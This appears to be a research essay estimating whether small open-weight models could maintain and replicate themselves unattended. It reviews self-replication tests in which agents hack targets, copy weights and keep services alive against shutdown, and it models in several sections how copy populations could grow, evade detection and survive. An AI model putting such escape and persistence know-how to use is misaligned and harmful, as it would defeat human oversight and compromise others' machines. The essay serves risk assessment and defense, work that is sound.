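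The most relevant experiment for server maintenance is by Yao and colleagues, who trained a model on only about 800 debugging and system tasks and tested it on eight kinds of task from the same collection. Its overall success rate rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, compared with 53.9% for a model trained on all eight kinds. Its success rate on data tasks, which it was not trained on, rose from 29.2% to 47.7%. But all the tasks came from one generator, so they are probably more alike than real jobs are.

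There is little evidence that the gains extend to much longer runs. Training attempts were limited to 64 commands for Tmax, 32 turns for ReTerm and 16 turns for Yao and colleagues' 8B model. *K2-Horizon* reports that extensive training on longer tasks made the 3.7B and 7B models prone to repetitive loops. The K2 Team had to add a short final stage that trained the models to avoid loops like those in their own outputs.

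### New abilities or more frequent success

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce something the model has already done. Critics therefore suspect that it makes solutions the model can already find more frequent without adding new ones.

Yao and colleagues found some support for this at the level of individual skills. They had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 basic skills, such as installing a package or running a test suite, appeared in each run before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that were rare before training mostly stayed rare, but the model changed which skills it used for which task. Habits such as checking before finishing also predicted success much better than the presence of any skill.

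On a long task, though, a model may know every command it needs but combine them correctly only once in a thousand attempts, which is too rarely to be useful. If training raises that rate to one in three, the model has gained something close to a new ability, even if it has learned no new commands.

Repeated attempts test more directly whether training only makes reachable solutions more frequent. If it does, an untrained model should nearly catch up when it gets several tries. FriendliAI's *data agent 4b normal final*, a model card for a 4B model trained on data-analysis tasks, reports scores on 366 new tasks. The trained model led by 4.3 points with one attempt (64.3% to 60.0%) and by 5.1 points with four (79.1% to 74.0%), so the untrained model didn't catch up. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single model card, and four attempts are too few to reveal solutions that the untrained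 model finds one time in a hundred.

Training can also improve recovery, at least when it targets recovery directly. Xie and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate a stronger model repairing the 9B's own failed attempts. This raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%, although imitating more general solutions had made the same base model worse. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought the score to 28.0%, while reinforcement learning with recovery groups brought it to 34.8%.

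Those scores seem to come from single runs over 89 tasks, so the last gap is six tasks and could be partly luck. The model also recovered more often from all five types of error that Xie and colleagues tracked, which is more convincing. They measured this with a judge model and then checked its labels by hand.

Even so, the model recovered from at most 32% of errors in planning, implementation, checking or time management. It did better only with misused commands, which usually produce an error message. By the recovery formula given earlier, an agent that repairs 32% of its errors can finish tasks only about 1.5 times as long as one that repairs none.

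## What unlimited retries can and cannot repair

An agent with no deadline can make up for a low success rate by trying again. If each attempt at a task succeeds 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Each attempt takes about 72 minutes on a home graphics card, by the earlier estimate, so 20 attempts take a day. After 44 attempts, a little over two days, the chance of at least one success is 99%.

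This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the agent can tell when one has worked, and that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. An agent working alone on a live machine can't rely on any of these assumptions.

### Tasks that never yield

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on repeated attempts. It tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records and changes them. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and the attempt fails if the agent makes even one wrong or extra change.

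| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed at least once in 20 | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 78.5% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 29.2% | 0% |

If Qwen3.8-27B had a 51.7% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its chance of failing a given task 20 times in a row would be about one in two million. It failed all 20 attempts on 54 of the 507 tasks. Some of those may still be possible, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a task would fail all 20 attempts 82% of the time. But about a tenth of the tasks are either beyond the model or would take it many more attempts.

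Qwen3.8-27B passed 453 tasks at least once, compared with 401 for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 was far more consistent, succeeding in 84% of attempts on the tasks that each model passed at least once, compared with 58% for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B therefore gains more from retries, and would overtake Opus 5 on this benchmark with unlimited retries and a perfect verifier.

I would not use the first column of successes to rank the models by ability, because Li and colleagues count software errors as failures. Also, a model that consistently interprets a company's policy differently from the benchmark will fail the same task every time.

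Other repeated tests show the same clustering. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 19.3% of individual runs and passed all five runs in 13.8% of five-run sequences. If runs were independent and every task had the same chance of success, only 0.03% of sequences would pass. Agents passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of those every time. Reliability is also hard to measure. Two sets of runs used the same Claude Sonnet configuration on overlapping tasks, yet 25.3% of tasks had mixed results in one set and 46.0% in the other.

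A harness can make an agent more likely to succeed at least once without making it succeed consistently. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a simple agent with single-pass code generation on 17 tasks. The agent raised pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) for all six models, but raised pass^3 (success in all three) for only four. The highest pass^3 of any model and harness combination was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands.

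Retries may help least on long tasks, where weak models fail most often. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models, whose average success rate fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest. Mistral Nemo's rate fell from 53.5% to 8.1%. The four best models became less consistent as tasks grew longer. The other six showed much less of this effect, and some became more consistent because they failed nearly every task.

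Retries also help less when the attempts are alike. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran every model on AgentFloor at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks its most likely next token. Repeating a prompt at that setting mostly repeats the answer, so much of the variety between runs came from rewording the tasks. Gemma 4 26B passed none of its 49 planning runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from zero to about 6%. At 6%, 20 independent attempts would have a 71% chance of at least one success, while at zero, retrying would never work. More randomness, a different prompt or a second model would make the attempts less alike.

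### Recognising success

An agent that retries until it succeeds has to know when to stop. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and a the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong result. If the verifier accepts every correct result, then:

share of accepted results that are correct = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × a)

If s is 10% and a is 5%, the share of accepted results that are correct is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 69%. Extra attempts can't raise that share, because the agent stops at the first result the verifier accepts. With up to 20 attempts, the agent ends with a correct result 66% of the time, a wrong result that the verifier accepted 30% of the time, and no accepted result 4% of the time.

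The harder the task, the better the verifier has to be:

| Success per attempt | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong results | Accepts 5% | Accepts 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% correct | 95% | 60% |
| 10% | 92% correct | 69% | 14% |
| 1% | 50% correct | 17% | 1.5% |

The last column shows roughly what an agent achieves if it treats any attempt that ends without an error as a success. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, ended the conversation normally and received no explicit error from its last tool call. Asking the model whether it succeeded may be no better, because small models are poor judges of their own work.

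A second check helps if it fails in different cases from the first. If two independent checks each accept 5% of wrong results, only 0.25% of wrong results pass both, which raises the share of accepted results that are correct from 69% to 98%. But two checks written by the same model may well miss the same fault.

A test request to the server can verify much of server maintenance well enough, but no test can show in advance whether a hosting company will accept next month's payment.

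### Five small models and Claude Fable 5

Retries work best on problems with a clear test and no penalty for a wrong answer. Competitive programming fits that description well and is the setting of *GVS5H*, a widely reported project by slee-persis. Its headline claim is that five Qwen3.8-27B models match Claude Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench Hard, either for a fifth of the price or on a single GPU. The five are instances of the same model, so one copy of the weights can serve them all.

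Blanco (2026), in *¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?*, reports scores of 92.4% for the small-model team and 90.4% for Fable 5. Each instance in the team starts with an empty context and does part of the job, with no extra training. If the test had 100 problems, as Blanco implies, the score from a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 2-point lead supports the claim that the team matched Fable 5 but not that it did better.

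An outside reproduction covered only ten problems. It used Memdoor, a coding agent that runs fixed workflows, and cost a median of $0.39 per round. *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard* reports a score of 9.6 for the team of five Qwen3.8-27B models and 8.0 for Fable 5, a difference of fewer than two problems if the scores are out of ten.

Fable 5 also had only a single call in that reproduction, while the small models could divide the work and check it. A fairer test would let Fable 5 work the same way. The team of small models may also not have had to improve much on a single model's score, since Qwen reports 90.3% on LiveCodeBench for Qwen3.8-27B working alone, though on a different mix of problems.

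The result still suggests that on short problems with good tests, extra computation can close most of the remaining gap to a frontier model from a few months ago. It is weak evidence that the same is true of running a server, where a bad attempt can change the machine.

### Failures that end the run

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability s and ends in a fatal failure with probability f. A fatal failure is one the agent can't come back from, such as deleting the only copy of its weights. Any other failure leaves everything as it was, and the agent tries again. The chance c of eventually completing the task is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of a harmless failure followed by eventual success:

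c = s + (1 − s − f) × c

Solving for c gives:

c = s ÷ (s + f)

This is the earlier formula for repairs on a live machine, with f as the chance of fatal damage on any attempt. An agent that has to complete 30 tasks in a row survives with probability c^30:

| Success per attempt | Fatal failure per attempt | Completes one task | Completes 30 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 6% |
| 50% | 1% | 98% | 55% |
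| 99% | 1% | 99% | 74% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 94% |

When an agent can retry without limit, its chance of surviving unattended depends on the ratio f ÷ s, where f is the chance that an attempt destroys the agent and s is the chance that it completes the task. This ratio is the expected number of fatal failures per completed task. When it is small, the chance of surviving N tasks is about e^(−N × f ÷ s). An agent that nearly always succeeds but has a 1% chance of destroying itself on each attempt therefore survives no better than one that fails nine times in ten and has a 0.1% chance, because the ratio is about 0.01 for both.

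Benchmarks measure s. Because s can't rise above 100%, an agent that already succeeds half the time can at most halve the ratio by raising s. On Li and colleagues' tasks, replacing Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 5 would lower the ratio by a factor of only 1.3 if both models had the same f. Taking a snapshot before each risky change could plausibly lower it by a factor of ten. But small models may well have a higher f, since they are more overconfident and worse at checking their work. Apparently nobody has measured f.

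If a task is impossible for the agent (s = 0), retrying never completes it, but every attempt still carries the risk f. At f = 1%, 69 attempts at a repair it can't do give the agent an even chance of destroying the installation. It would do better to give up and keep running the old version, if the old version still works.

If one in ten necessary tasks is impossible for an agent however often it retries, the agent has only a 4% chance of completing 30 necessary tasks, even if it makes no fatal mistakes. Routine upkeep is probably easier than this, and many tasks have a workaround.

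The evidence on damage is indirect. In 43% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the database contained an unwanted extra change or side effect. Few such changes would be fatal to an agent, but on a machine that is never restored, they can lower s and raise f on later attempts, so the formula is optimistic for such a machine.

### How long unattended runs have ended

Simulated businesses are the best-known long tests of this kind, and an agent that loses money in one can't undo the loss by retrying. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark from the testing company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent must handle dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Its score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make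 about $63,000, and even the top models earn a small fraction of that.

In a later version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition probably reduced all three models' earnings, so their balances are only loosely comparable with the human estimate.

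Agents have had more trouble with real machines. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices that one agent ran while another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000, and their purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The business failed financially. People could put in more money, but an agent on its own couldn't count on that.

Project Vend, a similar trial by Andon Labs and Anthropic, lost money in its first phase as mistakes and exploitable discounts compounded, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so it is unclear which of them helped. These agents also had human support. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines whose agents made every business decision but could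 pay the company's staff to restock them.

A run can also stall without any disaster. Zhang and colleagues describe a group of coding agents that had a budget of a billion tokens to optimise a GPU program. The last improvement came at 231 million tokens. After that, the agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and they made no tool calls in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

The software prompted these agents to continue and restarted them, but each restart resumed the conversation in which the agent had decided to stop, so it was hardly a new attempt. Zhang and colleagues also cite a comparison in which long coding sessions improved faster than independent attempts at first but later fell behind. Several shorter sessions can therefore make better use of the same budget.

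Telling an agent to keep going has mixed effects too. In *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem*, Azam tried the built-in modes that keep two frontier models working towards a goal. The extra time sometimes led to a better solution, but at other times the model spent it developing a bad idea.

All the models named in these accounts are far too large to run on a gaming graphics card. A small model would probably stall or go broke sooner, but that is a guess.

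### Copies as parallel retries

A lone agent with any fixed risk of fatal failure eventually fails. It can get around this by copying itself, because one copy can fail while others continue.

Mathematicians model such a population as a branching process, in which m is the average number of working successors a copy leaves before it fails. A working successor is one that runs and can make further copies. If m is below 1, the population is certain to die out, however large it is at the start. With m at 0.9, a population that starts with a thousand copies will average less than one copy after 66 generations. If m is above 1, the population may persist, though it can still die out through bad luck while it is small.

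The fatal-failure formula gives a rough value for m. Suppose a copy needs to complete 30 tasks to set up one successor, including its own upkeep in the meantime, and keeps making successors until it fails. Let C be its chance of finishing one successor before a fatal failure. Then:

m = C ÷ (1 − C)

chance of extinction from one copy = (1 − C) ÷ C, if C is above 50%

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 1% chance of fatal failure, C is 6% and m is 0.06, so the population soon dies out. If the chance of fatal failure is 0.1% and the chance of success stays the same, C rises to 74% and m to 2.9. A population that starts from a single copy then dies out 35% of the time, and one that starts from ten almost never does. Reducing the risk of fatal failure tenfold therefore changes the outcome from near-certain collapse to likely growth. The replication tests in the next section measure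 part of C.

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of one model have the same weights and blind spots, so if one can't handle a software update, the others that install it probably can't either. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two parallel agents built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. Their work overlapped again on the next feature, although one had posted a note claiming it.

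Copies can also depend on the same outside services. A hosting company might close every account that shares a payment method, or defenders might learn to recognise one copy and use that to find the rest. If an event that stops every copy has a 2% chance each month, the population has a 30% chance of lasting five years, regardless of its size.

Milder shared shocks can also make the population die out. If m alternates between 2 in good generations and 0.4 in bad ones, the population multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 over each pair of generations, so it dies out even though m averages 1.2. The average also falls if the copies use up the machines they can access, because each new copy then has more trouble finding a place to run.

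## Tests of whether small models can keep themselves running

To keep itself running, an agent must obtain its weights and get them running on some machine, keep the server working, keep access to computing power (which usually means paying for it), and recover when something breaks. Researchers have mostly tested the first of these, because a test takes an hour or two and has a clear result, which is whether the new copy answers a message. Testing the other three properly would take weeks or months.

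| Requirement | What researchers have tested on small models |
|---|---|
| Obtain and run the weights | Several studies since 2025, with working copies in up to 70% of runs |
| Keep the server working | One study, of models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Keep access to computing power and pay for it | Access to machines that the researchers had prepared, but apparently never payment |
| Recover from faults | Mostly faults that came up while making a copy |

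### Early tests and what they supplied

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides the problem in a similar way, with tasks that cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting a model up on new hardware, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

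If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet that threshold. RepliBench also tested each skill separately, and an agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The institute later reported that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested the whole sequence at once in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the machine they were running on. Qwen2.5-72B produced a working copy in 9 of 10 runs and Llama-3.1-70B in 5 of 10. Both models are too large for the consumer-GPU class. An earlier trial with 4-bit versions on two machines with mid-range graphics cards also produced a working copy, but the researchers give no success rate.

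Their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), included smaller models and a separate target machine. It tested 32 systems ten times each, and 11 of them succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 7 runs and Qwen2.5-14B in 3, although the paper's introduction gives a success rate of 10% for a 14-billion-parameter model. With only ten runs, 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

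Critics objected that these tests supplied most of what a replicating agent would need. The researchers gave each model the access details for the target, a folder with its own weights and code, scripts for starting the server, and data-centre graphics cards. The model had to work out how the parts fitted together and install some missing software. Most of the smaller models had 40 minutes, and models above 30 billion parameters had two hours. The task is close to reinstalling a program that already works, and computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, but the successful models often repaired installations that failed to start, which a virus can't do.

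### Where small models dropped out in Palisade's study

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, made the test harder in May 2026 by withholding access to the target. The agent had to break into a prepared server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. These are Air and colleagues' results, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Runs | Gained full access | Copied the weights | Started the server | Copy answered |
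|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | – | – | – | 33% |

Counting refusals as failures lowers Qwen3.6-27B's score to 27% and GPT-5.4's to 15%. For an open-weight model, the score that doesn't count refusals as failures is more relevant, because anyone can train the model not to refuse.

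The two Qwen3.6 models failed at different points. Of the 27B model's 48 runs, 20 failed before it gained access, one failed between that point and starting the server, and 11 failed when it tried to start the server. The 35B-A3B model gained access more often, in 25 runs, but in 15 of those it never launched the second agent that was supposed to do the copying, and six more ended before the weights had arrived.

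Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the second agent's launch to full context windows and timeouts rather than a lack of ability. That distinction matters less on a gaming card, where the smaller context window and slower speed would probably make both problems worse.

Once the weights were in place, Qwen3.6-27B started a server 16 out of 27 times (59%). This may be the most useful figure for self-maintenance, because an agent would face a similar job whenever an update broke its own installation. That rate is adequate if failed attempts are harmless.

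The 33% tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that they are equally capable. Closed models can't copy their own weights, so GPT-5.4 and the Claude models had to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which takes up about 119 GB and ran on two GPUs, whereas Qwen3.6-27B installed itself on one. Qwen3.6-27B also had a second agent with an empty context to do the copying, while the closed models did everything in a single session. There were so few runs that each 33% has a margin of error of 13 to 15 points.

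The rates are probably also out of date. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% nine months later. Nobody seems to have published results for Qwen3.8-27B on the same test.

Copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. There is no success rate for this demonstration, but Palisade tested the 122-billion-parameter model repeatedly. Its success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for a copy made by that copy, and 6% for the next, though the targets differed each time.

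All of these tests ran on data-centre cards with 80 GB of memory, more than three times what a gaming card has. Air and colleagues point out that the 27B model is small enough for consumer hardware, but they didn't run it there. Each target had a single simple weakness and no defences, and the prompt told the agent which machine to attack. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much weaker results on a network with even moderate monitoring.

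Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. That objection is weaker for small models, since a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B is about 17 GB, smaller than many video games.

### Cheaper hardware and harder sequences

Anthropic tested small models on much weaker devices in October 2026. Researchers split Gemma 4 26B across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 GB of memory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The boxes cost about $55 each, $825 in total, and the model ran, but slowly.

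A separate experiment tested whether an agent could spread to other machines. The researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices, put an agent on one and told it to install a working model on the others. The much larger open model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model completed every step, and those under 30 billion parameters could do only individual steps, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

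This seems to conflict with Palisade's result, in which a 27B model completed a whole sequence. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's task was harder, because its machines imitated household devices instead of servers with large graphics cards.

Small models did better, without any training, when each copy left notes for the next. Their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

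Anthropic estimated that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. No published test seems to show this yet. Nolan also quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, on how much help the experiment gave the agents. The researchers' software launched them, their instructions were to spread, and the target machines required no login. These conditions make the forecast less reliable for real networks, but they don't explain why the small models failed where GLM-5.2 succeeded.

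### Writing a program that reproduces

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested a different kind of copying. Each model had to write a short program that trains a tiny new language model, which then had to write out a working version of the program. A model passed if this continued for two generations. Each model had one conversation of up to five rounds and saw a report after each failure.

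Five of nine flagship models passed. Of the seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B passed. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally at 4 bits passed, even though the smallest, with up to 8 billion parameters, had ten conversations each.

Both open-weight models that passed fit on a gaming graphics card when compressed to 4 bits, so Hintze goes too far in concluding that models small enough to run locally can't yet write such a program. Hintze accessed both through a hosting service, however, so the test doesn't show whether they would still pass after compression. The local group was also mostly older models. Qwen3.8-27B failed where its predecessor passed, but each had only one conversation, so the difference could easily be chance.

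The result has little bearing on self-maintenance, because the program doesn't copy the model that wrote it. Hintze had a 0.6-billion-parameter model train its own successor from scratch, which took about three days on an RTX 5090. The successor kept only about a third of its parent's lead over random guessing on benchmarks. Copying the parent's weights file would have taken far less computation and preserved all of that lead.

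### Keeping the server working

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether models can keep themselves running, in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They ran 21 model configurations as services on a cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one, with ten runs in each of two situations. In the first, the service was overloaded, and the agent had to notice and start enough copies to restore it. In the second, an automated process kept shutting copies down. New copies in the same group would also be shut down, so the agent had to set up a separate group with at least three copies.

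| Model | Overload: started a copy | Overload: restored service | Shutdown: started a copy | Shutdown: kept service going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80–90% | 70–90% | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 70% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0–10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 70–90% | 40–70% |
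| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

(Ranges cover runs with and without reasoning.)

Size had a clear effect within the Qwen2.5 family. The 7B model never started a copy, while the 72B model always restored an overloaded service. But Qwen3-8B, from the next generation, did much better than the 32B model, so training can make up for a fourfold difference in size.

The second situation distinguishes starting a copy from keeping a service running. The configurations under 40 billion parameters started a copy in 47 of 90 runs but kept the service running in only one. They usually added copies that the automated process would shut down again. To keep the service running, an agent had to work out why its repair would not last, which is also a large part of maintaining a server.

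Size alone doesn't explain these scores, since OpenAI's o4-mini also scored zero. The instructions told the agent to keep its service available but didn't mention a separate group, so some models may have considered that option off limits. The small models are also at least a generation behind the current ones, which would probably do better. The cluster's software automates much of the process of starting a copy, so the test is easier in that respect than maintaining a home installation.

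### Paying for computing power

Apparently no one has tested whether a small model can earn money and spend it on hardware. In the replication studies, researchers either gave the agent the target machines or let it take them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded cost.

Air and colleagues put the rent for the single card that ran Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for 30 days. Claude Opus 5's average final balance in the simulated vending competition, $11,182, would cover that rent for roughly 8 to 15 months. No small model has been shown to earn as much, even in a simulation.

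Qwen3-32B started more copies than it needed in 80% to 100% of the overload runs, while the Claude models never did. On rented hardware, each extra copy would add as much to the bill as a needed one.

An agent can avoid paying for its computing by running on a machine that somebody else pays for. If the owner knows about the agent, they can switch it off. If the owner doesn't know, the agent has to stay unnoticed for as long as it runs, and none of the studies with small models measured whether they can do that for months.

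### Recovering from faults

Pan and colleagues hand-labelled the obstacles their models ran into while copying themselves, such as unsuitable commands and missing software. Llama-3.3-70B resolved around 90% of them. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, resolved about twice as large a share as Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters and never produced a working copy. Doubling the rate matters a lot because an agent that resolves 45% of its obstacles leaves more than five times as many unresolved as one that resolves 90%.

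Most of these obstacles produce an error message within seconds, and the replication tests ended as soon as the copy answered. The tests therefore did not cover faults that develop slowly and without an error message on an unattended server.

The agents themselves caused some of the worst faults. In one of the failed runs from 2024, an agent that couldn't get its copy to start suspected a conflict and shut down its own model server, which ended the run. One fatal failure in 20 runs gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, which nobody has measured properly. A supervisor program could have restarted the server. Qwen2.5-72B set one up when Pan and colleagues told it to protect its own process, but they tried this only once.

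Agents also failed in other ways on ordinary faults. Some acted on the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen3-8B picked the first service on a list, assumed it was its own, and changed it. Others kept checking the system's state until time ran out and never attempted a repair.

### Many copies or one that lasts

A 33% success rate is arguably not reassuring, because a copying agent loses little when an attempt fails and so doesn't need to be reliable. Air and colleagues note that making one copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third of attempts worked, the population would double about every two and a half hours and pass eight billion in less than four days.

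Suitable machines would run out before that happened, but it does show that the success rate is not the main constraint. Air and colleagues think the likely bottleneck is finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a large enough graphics card, but they didn't test this.

The reply is that a population also has to last. It tends to die out unless each copy leaves more than one working successor before it fails, as the branching-process result shows. On average:

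successors per copy = attempts per day × success rate × days the copy lasts

With 24 attempts a day and a one-in-three success rate, a copy needs to last only three hours, on average, to leave one successor, so poor upkeep hardly matters while machines are plentiful. If suitable machines become scarce and a copy finds only one a month, it has to last 90 days if it gets a single attempt at each machine, or 30 days if it can keep retrying the same machine until it succeeds.

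At 300 actions a day, the copy takes 27,000 actions in 90 days and can make only about one fatal mistake in that time. Most of the tests described here lasted a few hours at most.

The longest test seems to be an experiment with an AI-driven computer worm. CleverHans, a research group, describes the worm as a model running on one graphics card, joined to an agent framework that spreads across a network. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* reports that it ran unattended for seven days in each of 15 trials and reached an average of 62% of an isolated network of 33 machines, each with at least one known weakness. It took about five days to reach half of a test network. These figures measure how far the worm spread, not how long any single copy would have kept working.

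On this evidence, a small model could plausibly start a short outbreak among poorly defended machines well before it could maintain a lasting population. Defenders could then do a lot by making suitable machines scarce, since the fewer there are, the longer each copy has to survive for the population to last.
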